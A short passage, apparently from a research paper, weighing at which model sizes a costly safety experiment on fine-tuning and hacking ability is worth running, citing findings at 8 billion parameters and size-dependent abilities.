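For models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the full experiment is probably not worth this cost as a safety measure. The case is stronger from about 8 billion, because Zhuo and colleagues' 8B model could already solve some hacking challenges before fine-tuning. Their three collections would be enough to detect a large effect. But finding no effect in an 8B model should not reassure developers of much larger ones, because some abilities improve with training only above a certain model size. Ma and colleagues found this pattern for annotation repair on SWE-Proof.
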